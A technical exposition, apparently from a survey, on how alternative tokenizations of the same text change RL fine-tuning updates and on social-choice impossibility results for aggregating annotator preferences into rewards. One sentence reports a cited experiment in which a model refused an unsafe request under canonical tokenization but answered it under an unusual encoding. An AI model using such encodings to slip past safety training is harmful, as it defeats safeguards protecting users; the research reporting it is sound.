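Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. To encode a text, the tokenizer applies these merges in a fixed order, so it always gives the same text the same tokens, called the canonical encoding. But the shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary, so other token sequences also spell the text, and their number grows exponentially with the text's length. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang et al., 2024) calculates that its own abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ encodings in Llama 2's vocabulary.

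The model gives each encoding its own probability. The canonical one usually gets nearly all of the total, but for the word "tongueless", Gemma gives 47.4% to the canonical encoding, which splits the word in the middle of "tongue", and 51.8% to "tongue" followed by "less". Because a model samples one token at a time, it sometimes writes a non-canonical sequence. Geh and colleagues found that this becomes more likely as the text gets longer, and that most cases involve code or languages other than English.

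This matters when the software that generates responses passes them as plain text to the training software, which then has to split them into tokens again. If the model generated "T" and "he", the trainer will adjust the probability of "The", a token the model didn't generate, even though the text and its reward are the same.

### Which parts of an update depend on tokens

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and REINFORCE raises or lowers this sum. Suppose the model would begin a response with the token "The" 30% of the time and with "T" 0.1% of the time. If a rewarded response begins with the token "The", REINFORCE raises that token's raw score in proportion to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the same text is split so that it begins with "T", REINFORCE lowers the raw score of "The" in proportion to 0.3, because raising one token's probability lowers the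 scores of the others.

PPO and GRPO also calculate an importance ratio for each token, which is its current probability divided by its probability before the update began. Clipping stops a token from contributing to the gradient once its ratio has moved too far in the rewarded direction, for instance above 1.2. Suppose a word in a good response has become 1.3 times as likely. The word exceeds the limit if it is a single token, but if it is split into two tokens that are each 1.14 times as likely, neither does. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, uses one ratio for the whole response, but this ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it still depends on the number of tokens.

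GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a re-encoding that turns 100 tokens into 110 reduces each token's weight by 9%. It would also change a per-token penalty. Dividing by length has side effects even without re-encoding. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, found the same division in several open-source versions of PPO and recommend dividing by a constant instead. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the division favors short responses when most are correct and long ones when most are wrong, and the bias is stronger in GSPO. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that averaging over all the tokens in a group instead makes the balance between correct and incorrect responses depend on which kind is longer.

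Length normalization can make an update lower the expected reward. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) gives an example in which a model succeeds in one step 10% of the time, succeeds in 100 steps 80% of the time, and fails after 100 steps the other 10% of the time. Dividing by length gives the short success 100 times the weight of the other outcomes. The update therefore makes the short success more likely, but partly at the expense of the long success, and the failure rate rises slightly. In this example, the update lowers the expected reward whenever the long responses are more than about 33 times as long as the short one. The harm may be temporary, since in a simulation of another task, length-normalized training lost reward at first but later overtook training without normalization.

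The KL penalty also depends on how text is split into tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that developers commonly estimate the divergence between two models' responses by summing per-token estimates. Suppose the policy and the reference model give every string the same probability, but the reference model writes "The" as two tokens 1% of the time and the policy does so half the time. Each time the policy writes "The", this difference adds an average of 1.61 nats to the KL divergence between their token sequences, although no reader could tell their outputs apart.

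The gradient of the penalty can also depend on how the text is split into tokens. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that the gradient for a whole response is the sum of the token-level gradients plus a term for how each token affects the divergence at later tokens. Code that omits this term would be exact for a one-token response, but generally not for the same text split into two tokens.

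### An objective for whole strings

A developer could avoid re-encoding effects by working with the probability of the string s, which is the sum of the probabilities of all its encodings v:

p(s) = Σ p(v)

Its gradient is a weighted average over the encodings:

∇ log p(s) = Σ p(v | s) ∇ log p(v)

For "tongueless", the canonical encoding would get a weight of 0.474 and the other common one 0.518, no matter which encoding the model had sampled, so the update would be exactly invariant to re-encoding. But Geh and colleagues prove that calculating the sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist.

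For most text, the probability of the canonical encoding is a good substitute for the sum over all encodings. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated this sum by sampling encodings. Using the sum instead changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, but by more for text with long, complex words.

If the reward depends only on the text, the exact optimum of KL-penalized training gives the same distribution over strings whether the developer defines the problem on tokens or on strings. The closed-form solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each encoding of a string by the same factor, exp(r/β), so the string's total probability is multiplied by that factor too. Tokenization still affects the individual updates and the policy at which a real run stops.

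### Two updates from one checkpoint

In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (November 2026) measured how much an update changes when the same text is split into different tokens. They trained models with rewards from an automatic checker. Starting from the same checkpoint, they calculated two updates on a batch of eight responses, one with the tokens the model had sampled and the other after splitting some of those tokens in two. The prompts, text, rewards and advantages were the same. Each update consisted of four AdamW steps, and in most experiments it changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights.

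They measured the difference between two updates u and u′ as

c = ‖u − u′‖ / average of ‖u‖ and ‖u′‖

This is 0 for identical updates, 1.41 for perpendicular updates of equal length and 2 for opposite ones. To judge whether a given c is large, they also calculated an update on a different batch from the same task, and defined

R = average c after re-encoding / average c with a different batch

If R is 1, splitting the tokens changes the update as much as replacing the data.

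Their main experiment used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Splitting one random token in each response (about one token in 25) gave an R of 0.556. The table shows how R rises with the share of tokens split.

| Model | 3% of tokens | 10% of tokens | About a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
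| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The three Qwen models share a vocabulary, and R shows no clear trend with their size. R also rose with the share of split tokens on grade-school math problems. Training all the parameters instead of an adapter lowered the average R on addition from 0.764 to 0.511.

Which token they split mattered as much as how many they split. The next table compares splitting the earliest, a random or the latest splittable token of each response. The third column is computed from the bare gradient instead of the four optimizer steps, since AdamW can exaggerate small differences. The last column is roughly the average cosine between the changes that splitting causes in different batches, so it would be near 0 if their directions were unrelated.

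| Token split | R | R for the gradient alone | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 0.715 | 0.614 | 0.160 |
| Random | 0.556 | 0.426 | 0.037 |
| Latest | 0.433 | 0.268 | 0.026 |

An early split changes the context for more of the response, but this doesn't fully explain the pattern. When Dong and Qin compared responses with the same share of tokens after the first split, R still differed between early, random and late splits. The earliest and latest tokens may also be different words with different probabilities.

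The shared direction matters because consistent differences add up over many batches instead of cancelling as random ones do. Splitting a third of the tokens gave 0.145 on the same measure at the first checkpoint and 0.092 after more training. Replacing the batch gave only 0.011. The researchers compared batches only within each checkpoint, so the direction might change during training.

They also tried five objectives that differed in whether they included importance ratios, clipping and length normalization. The simplest, which multiplies the summed log-probability by the advantage, had the smallest c, but its c was less than a tenth below that of GRPO's objective with the adapter and about a fifth below with all parameters trained. Most of the difference therefore comes from which tokens receive the gradient, and removing the token-counting parts of GRPO would not eliminate it.

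Two batches of only eight responses give very different updates, with an average cosine of 0.31. Updates from larger batches are more alike, but the shared part of the re-encoding effect doesn't shrink, so R should increase with batch size. If this reasoning is right, R would double at about 650 responses per batch for one randomly placed split, and at about 160 for one early split. A large R doesn't necessarily mean that the models write differently, because R compares parameters, and different parameters can produce similar text.

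### Why no weighting makes the updates agree

All five objectives depend on the tokens, and Dong and Qin prove that no objective can avoid this in a simple model. The model has four possible strings, aa, ab, ba and bb, and two tokenizations. One treats each string as a single token, and the other treats each letter as a token. Each tokenization has its own table of probabilities. The first table has one row, with an entry for every string. The second has a row for the first letter, one for the letter after a, and one for the letter after b. Each string initially has the same probability in both tables.

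Suppose the model samples ab and takes a gradient step. In the one-row table, the step raises the score of ab and lowers the score of every other string in proportion to that string's probability. If ba has a probability of 0.3 and bb 0.1, a step of size 1 lowers their scores by 0.3 and 0.1, so the ratio of their probabilities falls from 3 to 2.46. In the letter-by-letter table, the step changes only the row for the first letter and the row after a. The ratio of ba to bb depends only on the row after b, so it stays at 3.

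Length normalization, importance ratios and clipping can only make these steps larger or smaller. The ratio in the first table stays at 3 only if the step is zero, so the two tables can agree only in that case. The probabilities in the second table must then also stay the same, which requires both of its row changes to be zero. The one exception is when ba and bb are equally likely, but a general rule must also work for other probabilities.

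Defining the objective on strings wouldn't remove the difference, because each string has only one encoding under each tokenization. The difference comes from how the tables store the same distribution. Updating the string probabilities directly would avoid it, but a language model has far too many possible strings for that. The proof doesn't cover real networks, whose parameters affect all contexts at once. The evidence for real networks is the experiment with five objectives.

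### Re-encoding in practice

The experiments split far more tokens than re-encoding normally changes. Dong and Qin had four models answer 256 prompts eight times each in three settings, then decoded the responses and encoded them again, as a trainer that receives only text would. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on mathematics problems, this changed the tokens in 4.1% of responses without a chat template and 5.2% with one. In the other settings, it changed at most 0.39% of responses. Re-encoding never affected more than 0.08% of tokens, while the splitting experiments split at least about 3%. Most of the changes from re-encoding merged tokens instead of splitting them.

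To see whether re-encoding affects the final model, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a fixed set of responses to math problems, once with the sampled tokens and once with a tenth of them split. The model trained on the original tokens was more accurate in 14 of 18 pairs of runs. If neither version had an advantage, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time. The average difference was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Differences between runs that varied only in data order had a standard deviation of 9.9 points, so 18 pairs are too few to measure a small effect precisely.

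The researchers' preregistered analysis excluded pairs in which the model trained on the original tokens ended below 10% accuracy, and it found a difference of 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. But this rule removes runs in which the original tokens did badly, and both excluded pairs favored the split tokens, so the researchers rightly emphasize the result for all pairs. The experiment also split more than 100 times the share of tokens that re-encoding changed in the audit, so the harm from re-encoding unchanged text is probably small in most pipelines.

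### How far trained models ignore the split

A trained model may give similar answers however a prompt is split into tokens, even if its training updates depend on the split. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) studied how this develops in OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They split programming problems into tokens in many different ways and compared the model's internal activations. During pretraining, the activations for different splits of the same problem became more similar in every layer they examined except the last, where the average difference grew.

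The model's success on re-encoded problems rose gradually in pretraining and then sharply with supervised fine-tuning. DPO raised it further, and reinforcement learning added little. Success with the canonical encoding rose at the same stages and remained higher on average. But the model solved some problems only under an alternative encoding, so the remaining sensitivity isn't always harmful.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that fine-tuned models handle unusual encodings better because they have learned to answer users instead of continuing their text. Base models seem to treat an unusual encoding as misspelled text and continue it with misspellings of their own, such as "I aam glade". Across 20 benchmarks, three fine-tuned models kept between 73% and 93% of their performance when the researchers split the prompts into tokens at random.

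These tests were mainly in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested 27 languages and found average relative drops in performance of 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. The drops were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer breaks into more pieces. Most of the drop remained when the new encoding had about as many tokens as the old one, so longer inputs weren't the main cause.

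The effect of safety training can also depend on how the text is encoded. Dong and Qin cite a 2025 experiment by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck in which a model refused an unsafe request under the canonical encoding but answered it under an unusual one.

### A strong case for an unattainable requirement

The argument for invariance is stronger for re-encoding than for most of the other changes. Re-encoding leaves every character of a response the same, whereas a paraphrase may alter its tone. Annotators never see the tokens, so ignoring how the text was split loses nothing they could have meant to convey.

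Annotators' approval of an answer means the same thing however the answer is split into tokens. One objection is that some encodings improve a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 groups the digits of long numbers from the left, so that 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy on ten-digit arithmetic rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. But this is a reason to choose a good encoding for the model's input, not to interpret the approval differently.

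No known objective for token-based models makes the update exactly invariant without unacceptable drawbacks. Developers can still remove some of the dependence by dividing the loss by a constant instead of the number of tokens, so that a response's weight doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits it. Long and short responses then no longer have equal influence. According to Dong and Qin, Fei Ding and colleagues proved in July 2026 that when the reward depends only on the outcome, no length-based weighting can both keep the gradient unbiased and remove the effect of length. Developers can also prevent accidental re-encoding, so that the missing invariance matters less.

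### Keeping the tokens, varying them or using bytes

The simplest remedy is to pass the sampled tokens to the trainer. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes an agent-training system that does this by storing each token's ID and log-probability when the model generates it. In a multi-turn conversation, the system encodes only new messages, such as tool output, and leaves the model's earlier tokens unchanged. This ensures that training adjusts the choices the model actually made, as the policy-gradient derivation assumes, but it doesn't make the algorithm invariant. It also can't help with responses written by people, which have no sampled tokens.

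Developers can also prevent the model from writing non-canonical sequences. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) is mainly about customers who pay by the token and may be charged different prices for the same text. Its method rules out any next token that would make the sequence non-canonical and shares that token's probability among the others. Decoding and re-encoding the output then gives the same tokens. The method changes the model's output distribution, but usually only slightly, because the excluded tokens tend to have low probabilities.

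Training on varied encodings instead teaches the model to treat them alike. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. When they trained it only on canonical encodings, its accuracy fell by 29.8% on test questions split into tokens at random. Training on randomly split questions kept its accuracy almost constant however many tokens they split, and it did no worse on canonical text.

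The benefit was smaller in Ghosh and Jyothi's experiment, which fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English science questions and tested it in many languages. Fine-tuning on 30 varied encodings of each question raised accuracy on randomly split questions from 71.8% to 74.8%, but it also raised accuracy on canonically split questions from 78.3% to 81.8%. Random splitting therefore still lowered accuracy by 8.6% in relative terms, about the same as before fine-tuning. Both experiments measured answers, so they don't show whether training on varied encodings would also reduce R.

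A model that reads and writes single bytes has only one encoding for each string, which removes the ambiguity. Developers no longer have to train such a model from scratch. *Bolmo* (2025) converts an existing model for less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget, and *One Byte, One Token* (2026) converted one with 27 billion parameters in about 179 hours on eight GPUs. The latter model had new problems, such as output that breaks off in the middle of a multi-byte character, and the paper doesn't claim that it is stronger than the original. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) found that byte models trained with special techniques can outperform token-based ones as they grow, but the longer sequences require much more computation.

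Using bytes doesn't solve every problem with counting. In the standard encoding of text, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three, so dividing by length would still give a response a weight that depends on its script. Byte models may also group bytes into larger units internally. In *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026) sample the boundaries of these units at random during training, so the same text can again lead to different updates. For a developer mainly concerned about accidental re-encoding, keeping the sampled tokens takes much less work than replacing the model.

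## Requirements that conflict with one another

Several of the invariances considered so far seem reasonable on their own, but no algorithm can satisfy all of them and also have a few other basic properties. The best-known results of this kind come from social choice theory.

### A separate scale for each annotator

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet four conditions. When annotators rank responses, the first condition is that the method must produce a ranking whatever rankings the annotators hold. The second is that if every annotator prefers X to Y, X must rank above Y. The third is that the order of X and Y must depend only on how each annotator ranks those two responses. The fourth is that no annotator may be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

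Collecting scores instead of rankings does not necessarily avoid the problem, even though scores contain more information. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still applies if the result must not change when each annotator's scores are shifted and stretched independently of the others'. This invariance has some appeal because it prevents annotators from gaining influence by using extreme scores.

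This requirement brings the theorem back because it makes scores no more informative than rankings. Suppose one annotator gives X a score of 10 and Y a score of 0. Multiplying both scores by 0.1 and adding 5 turns them into 6 and 5. In the same way, we can turn any two scores that favor X into any other two that favor X. So if the order of X and Y may depend only on their scores, it can depend only on which annotators prefer X.

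Standardizing each annotator's scores makes the result invariant to how each annotator uses the scale, but it violates one of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose two annotators give X 10 and Y 9, while a third gives X 0 and Y 10. Rescaling each annotator's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives X an average of 0.67 and Y an average of 0.33. Now add a response Z, which the first two annotators score 0 and the third scores 5. X still averages 0.67, but Y rises to 0.93, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. This may be an improvement, since the scores for Z show that the first two annotators only slightly prefer X to Y, but the ranking of X and Y now depends on whether Z was in the sample.

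Training a reward model on pooled comparisons can also make the order of two responses depend on a third. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, stretching their private scales changes nothing. In that case, a reward model that can give each response any score always produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and lets no single annotator dictate the result. By Arrow's theorem, the order of two responses must then sometimes depend on a third. If annotators make Bradley–Terry errors, stretching their scales can also change the result, because larger reward gaps make an annotator's choices more consistent.

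### A copy that changes the winner

Suppose 35% of annotators rank A over C over B, 55% rank B over A over C, and 10% rank C over B over A. Then A beats B in 35% of comparisons and C in 90%, for an average win rate of 62.5%. B beats A in 65% and C in 55%, for an average of 60%. Now suppose we add a copy of B that ties with B and has the same win rates against A and C. The table also shows the rewards from a Bradley–Terry fit, with C's reward set to 0.

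| Response | Average win rate | Reward | Win rate with a copy of B | Reward with a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | 1.01 | 53.3% | 0.63 |
| B | 60.0% | 0.93 | 56.7% | 0.73 |
| C | 27.5% | 0 | 33.3% | 0 |

Adding the copy puts B ahead because A now faces its strongest opponent twice. The reward gaps are small, but training can magnify them. With β = 0.1, the closed-form optimum doubles the odds of A over B in the first case and divides them by 2.8 in the second.

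The fit ranks responses by average win rate because of how it balances observed and predicted wins. The standard regularized fit adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the Bradley–Terry loss. If annotators compare every pair equally often, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for each response x,

Σ P(x beats y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) + λ r(x)

where σ is the logistic function and the sums run over all responses y, counting x as tying with itself. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify this as the voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. It favors responses that are widely acceptable over divisive ones, and critics say that it rewards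 blandness. In the example, A leads at first although 55% of annotators rank B first.

Near-copies are common in training data because language models often express one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions in a sample depends on how the developer generated and filtered the responses as well as on what people prefer. A copy can change which response ranks first even if the copied response was not a contender. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, adding a copy of the last-placed response moves the second-placed one into first place.

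### Giving similar responses less weight

Procaccia and colleagues call an algorithm robust to approximate clones if adding a response sufficiently similar to an existing one has an arbitrarily small effect on the existing rewards and gives the new response nearly the same reward as the one it resembles. The standard way of fitting rewards fails this test even for exact copies. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but merging doesn't help with paraphrases.

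Their alternative weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. Each comparison is then weighted by the product of the two responses' weights. If A, B and C each have a weight of 1/3, adding an exact copy of B gives B and its copy 1/6 each. With self-comparisons counted as ties, A's weighted win rate stays at 58.3% and B's at 56.7%, so A remains ahead.

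To test this, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and play three types of annotator, who cared about food, art and romance to different degrees. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard fit, but hardly changed the average rewards under the weighted fit. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem and say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

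The weights remove the dependence on copies, but they require a measure of similarity, and the result then depends on that measure. Procaccia and colleagues used the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model produces to represent texts. Suppose an embedding puts A and C almost in the same place, perhaps because C repeats A's wording with one serious error. A and C might then get weights of 1/4 each and B 1/2. A's weighted win rate would be 52.5% and B's 55%, so B would win even with no copies present. The theorem behind the method assumes that annotators' rewards change only gradually with distance, and this embedding strains that assumption, since annotators prefer A to C 90% of the time.

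Similarity can also be defined by the annotators' rankings. In voting theory, two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how far two candidates are from this, either by the share of voters who rank them apart or by the average number of candidates in between. These measures can disagree too, as in an example where nine voters out of ten rank two candidates together but the tenth puts 98 others between them. Delemazure also proves that with four or more candidates, three well-known voting rules that are immune to exact clones are not immune to approximate ones, however close. But in data from Scottish elections, jury-style deliberations and figure skating, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one of them changed the winner.

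### A unanimous preference that training reverses

Real reward models cannot set each response's reward separately, because the same parameters score every response. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested two axioms on linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. Pareto optimality requires that a response get a higher reward than another if every annotator prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting violates both axioms, as does fitting with a broad class of other convex losses.

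For example, suppose responses differ only in formality and detail. Two thirds of annotators value detail ten times as much as formality, and one third care only about informality. R′ is slightly less formal and slightly more detailed than R, so every annotator prefers it. The last column shows the fit after rescaling the feature differences in every comparison to the same length.

| Response | Formality | Detail | Bradley–Terry reward | Reward with equal lengths |
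|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.21 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.61 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.01 | 0.005 | −0.002 | 0.014 |

The ordinary fit ranks R above R′. The disputed comparisons involve large differences in features, so they largely determine the weights, which are about 0.34 for formality and 0.19 for detail. With those weights, R′ loses more for informality than it gains for detail. Such a small gap would barely affect a policy, and the general proof also relies on nearly identical responses, so the theorem doesn't show that serious reversals are common.

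Ge and colleagues first considered fitting a reward only to the majority's choice on each pair of responses. This satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but they proved that no linear method that uses only majority choices can guarantee Pareto optimality. They then proposed leximax Copeland subject to Pareto. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority vote. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring response that a linear reward can place there without violating a unanimous preference. It satisfies both axioms, and if most annotators rank the same response first, the rule also ranks it first.

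The Copeland-based rule violates separability, which requires that if two groups of annotators each produce the same ranking, the combined group produces it too. Another rule, which minimizes disagreements with annotators, is separable but violates Pareto optimality. Adding Pareto optimality as a constraint makes it no longer separable. The Copeland-based rule also determines only the order of the rewards, while KL-penalized training depends on the gaps between them.

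*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that Pareto optimality can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. It also shows that a linear fit respects every unanimous preference, including those about unseen responses, if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space uniformly and have equal lengths, and at least two annotators differ. Even then, pairwise majority consistency can fail. The last column of the table shows a similar tradeoff. Equal lengths put R′ above R, but also Q above P, although two thirds of annotators prefer P.

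### One annotator per comparison

If the standard fit violates such basic axioms, its practical success needs explaining. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that developers usually pay only one annotator to label each comparison. They prove that if exactly one annotator labels every pair, and each response can have any reward, the fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks first any Condorcet winner, a response that wins all its pairwise contests. This is because a response's average win rate is then the share of opponents it beats, so a response that beats all of them must rank first. Pareto optimality and majority consistency can still fail. If the labels form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, all three rewards are equal, although every label on A and B favors A.

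This result guarantees agreement with the labels, which may differ from the majority's preferences. In the 35/55/10 example, B is the Condorcet winner in the population. But if a different random annotator labels each pair, B wins both its comparisons only about 36% of the time (0.65 × 0.55). The theorem therefore explains less of RLHF's success than it might seem to. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement "largely incidental", because it results from saving money on labels.

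If several annotators judge each pair, the paper recommends training on the majority's choice. With unrestricted rewards and complete rankings from every annotator, this ranks responses by Copeland score and satisfies all four axioms the paper considers. Copeland scores aren't robust to copies in general, although B leads with or without the copy in the 35/55/10 example. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one victory and so a score of 1. Adding a copy of B gives A a second victory and the highest score.

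### Ways out

One option is to replace an exact requirement with an approximate one. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate correction to each response's linear reward and calculate the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values of 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can't rank the middle response first, but adding a correction of 1.001 to that response's reward can. Such corrections don't exist for unseen responses, so Nasipuri and colleagues developed a method that penalizes the mistakes the linear part makes without them. On a dataset of real preferences, the resulting linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than a Bradley–Terry fit. For near-copies, a developer could add paraphrases to the sample, refit the reward model and see how much the other rewards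 change. The allowed change should be smaller when β is small, because training then magnifies changes in reward more.

A developer can also restrict the inputs for which a requirement must hold. Based on Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem, a developer might choose or reweight comparisons to cover feature space more evenly, though real data will never match the theorem's uniform ideal. For near-copies, a simpler restriction is to measure every response's win rate against the same fixed set of opponents. Adding a copy of B to the candidates then doesn't change A's or B's score. The choice of opponents still matters, but the developer makes it once instead of letting it vary with each sample.

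Feedback that makes intensities comparable between annotators removes the assumption behind Sen's result. If one point means the same for everyone, the only stretch that must leave the outcome unchanged is one applied equally to everyone's scores, and the developer can add the scores up. The stated payments discussed earlier provide such a unit if a dollar is worth the same to each annotator. Asking each person more questions can also help. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split between strong opposing preferences. With two comparisons from each person, indifferent annotators would contradict themselves about half the time, while committed ones rarely would. But, as noted earlier, an annotator can answer consistently without having a strong preference.

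Finally, the result can be random, which suits a language model because it samples its responses anyway. The simplest method picks an annotator at random and returns that person's favorite response. In the 35/55/10 example, it returns A 35% of the time, B 55% and C 10%, and adding a copy of B only splits B's 55%. The method ignores each annotator's scale, respects unanimous preferences and has no fixed dictator, and the chance that the chosen annotator prefers X to Y depends only on annotators' preferences between those two. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that annotators can't gain by misreporting their preferences. But the method returns C 10% of the time, although 90% of annotators prefer A to C. And if 1% of annotators rank a dangerous answer first, the model gives that answer 1% of the time.

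A maximal lottery avoids some of this. It is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in average pairwise votes. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it, so it always gives B in the 35/55/10 example. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, it randomizes among the responses. For example, if A beats B with 70% of the vote, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 60%, the lottery gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Exact copies only divide a response's share, but in the 35/55/10 example, a near-copy of B that 51% of annotators preferred to B, and that did equally well against A and C, would take all of B's probability. This is harmless if the two express the same answer. A dangerous answer that 1% of annotators favor would get no probability if the other 99% preferred the same safe one, but a dangerous answer with majority support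 could still win. To rule that out, a developer has to impose a separate safety constraint.
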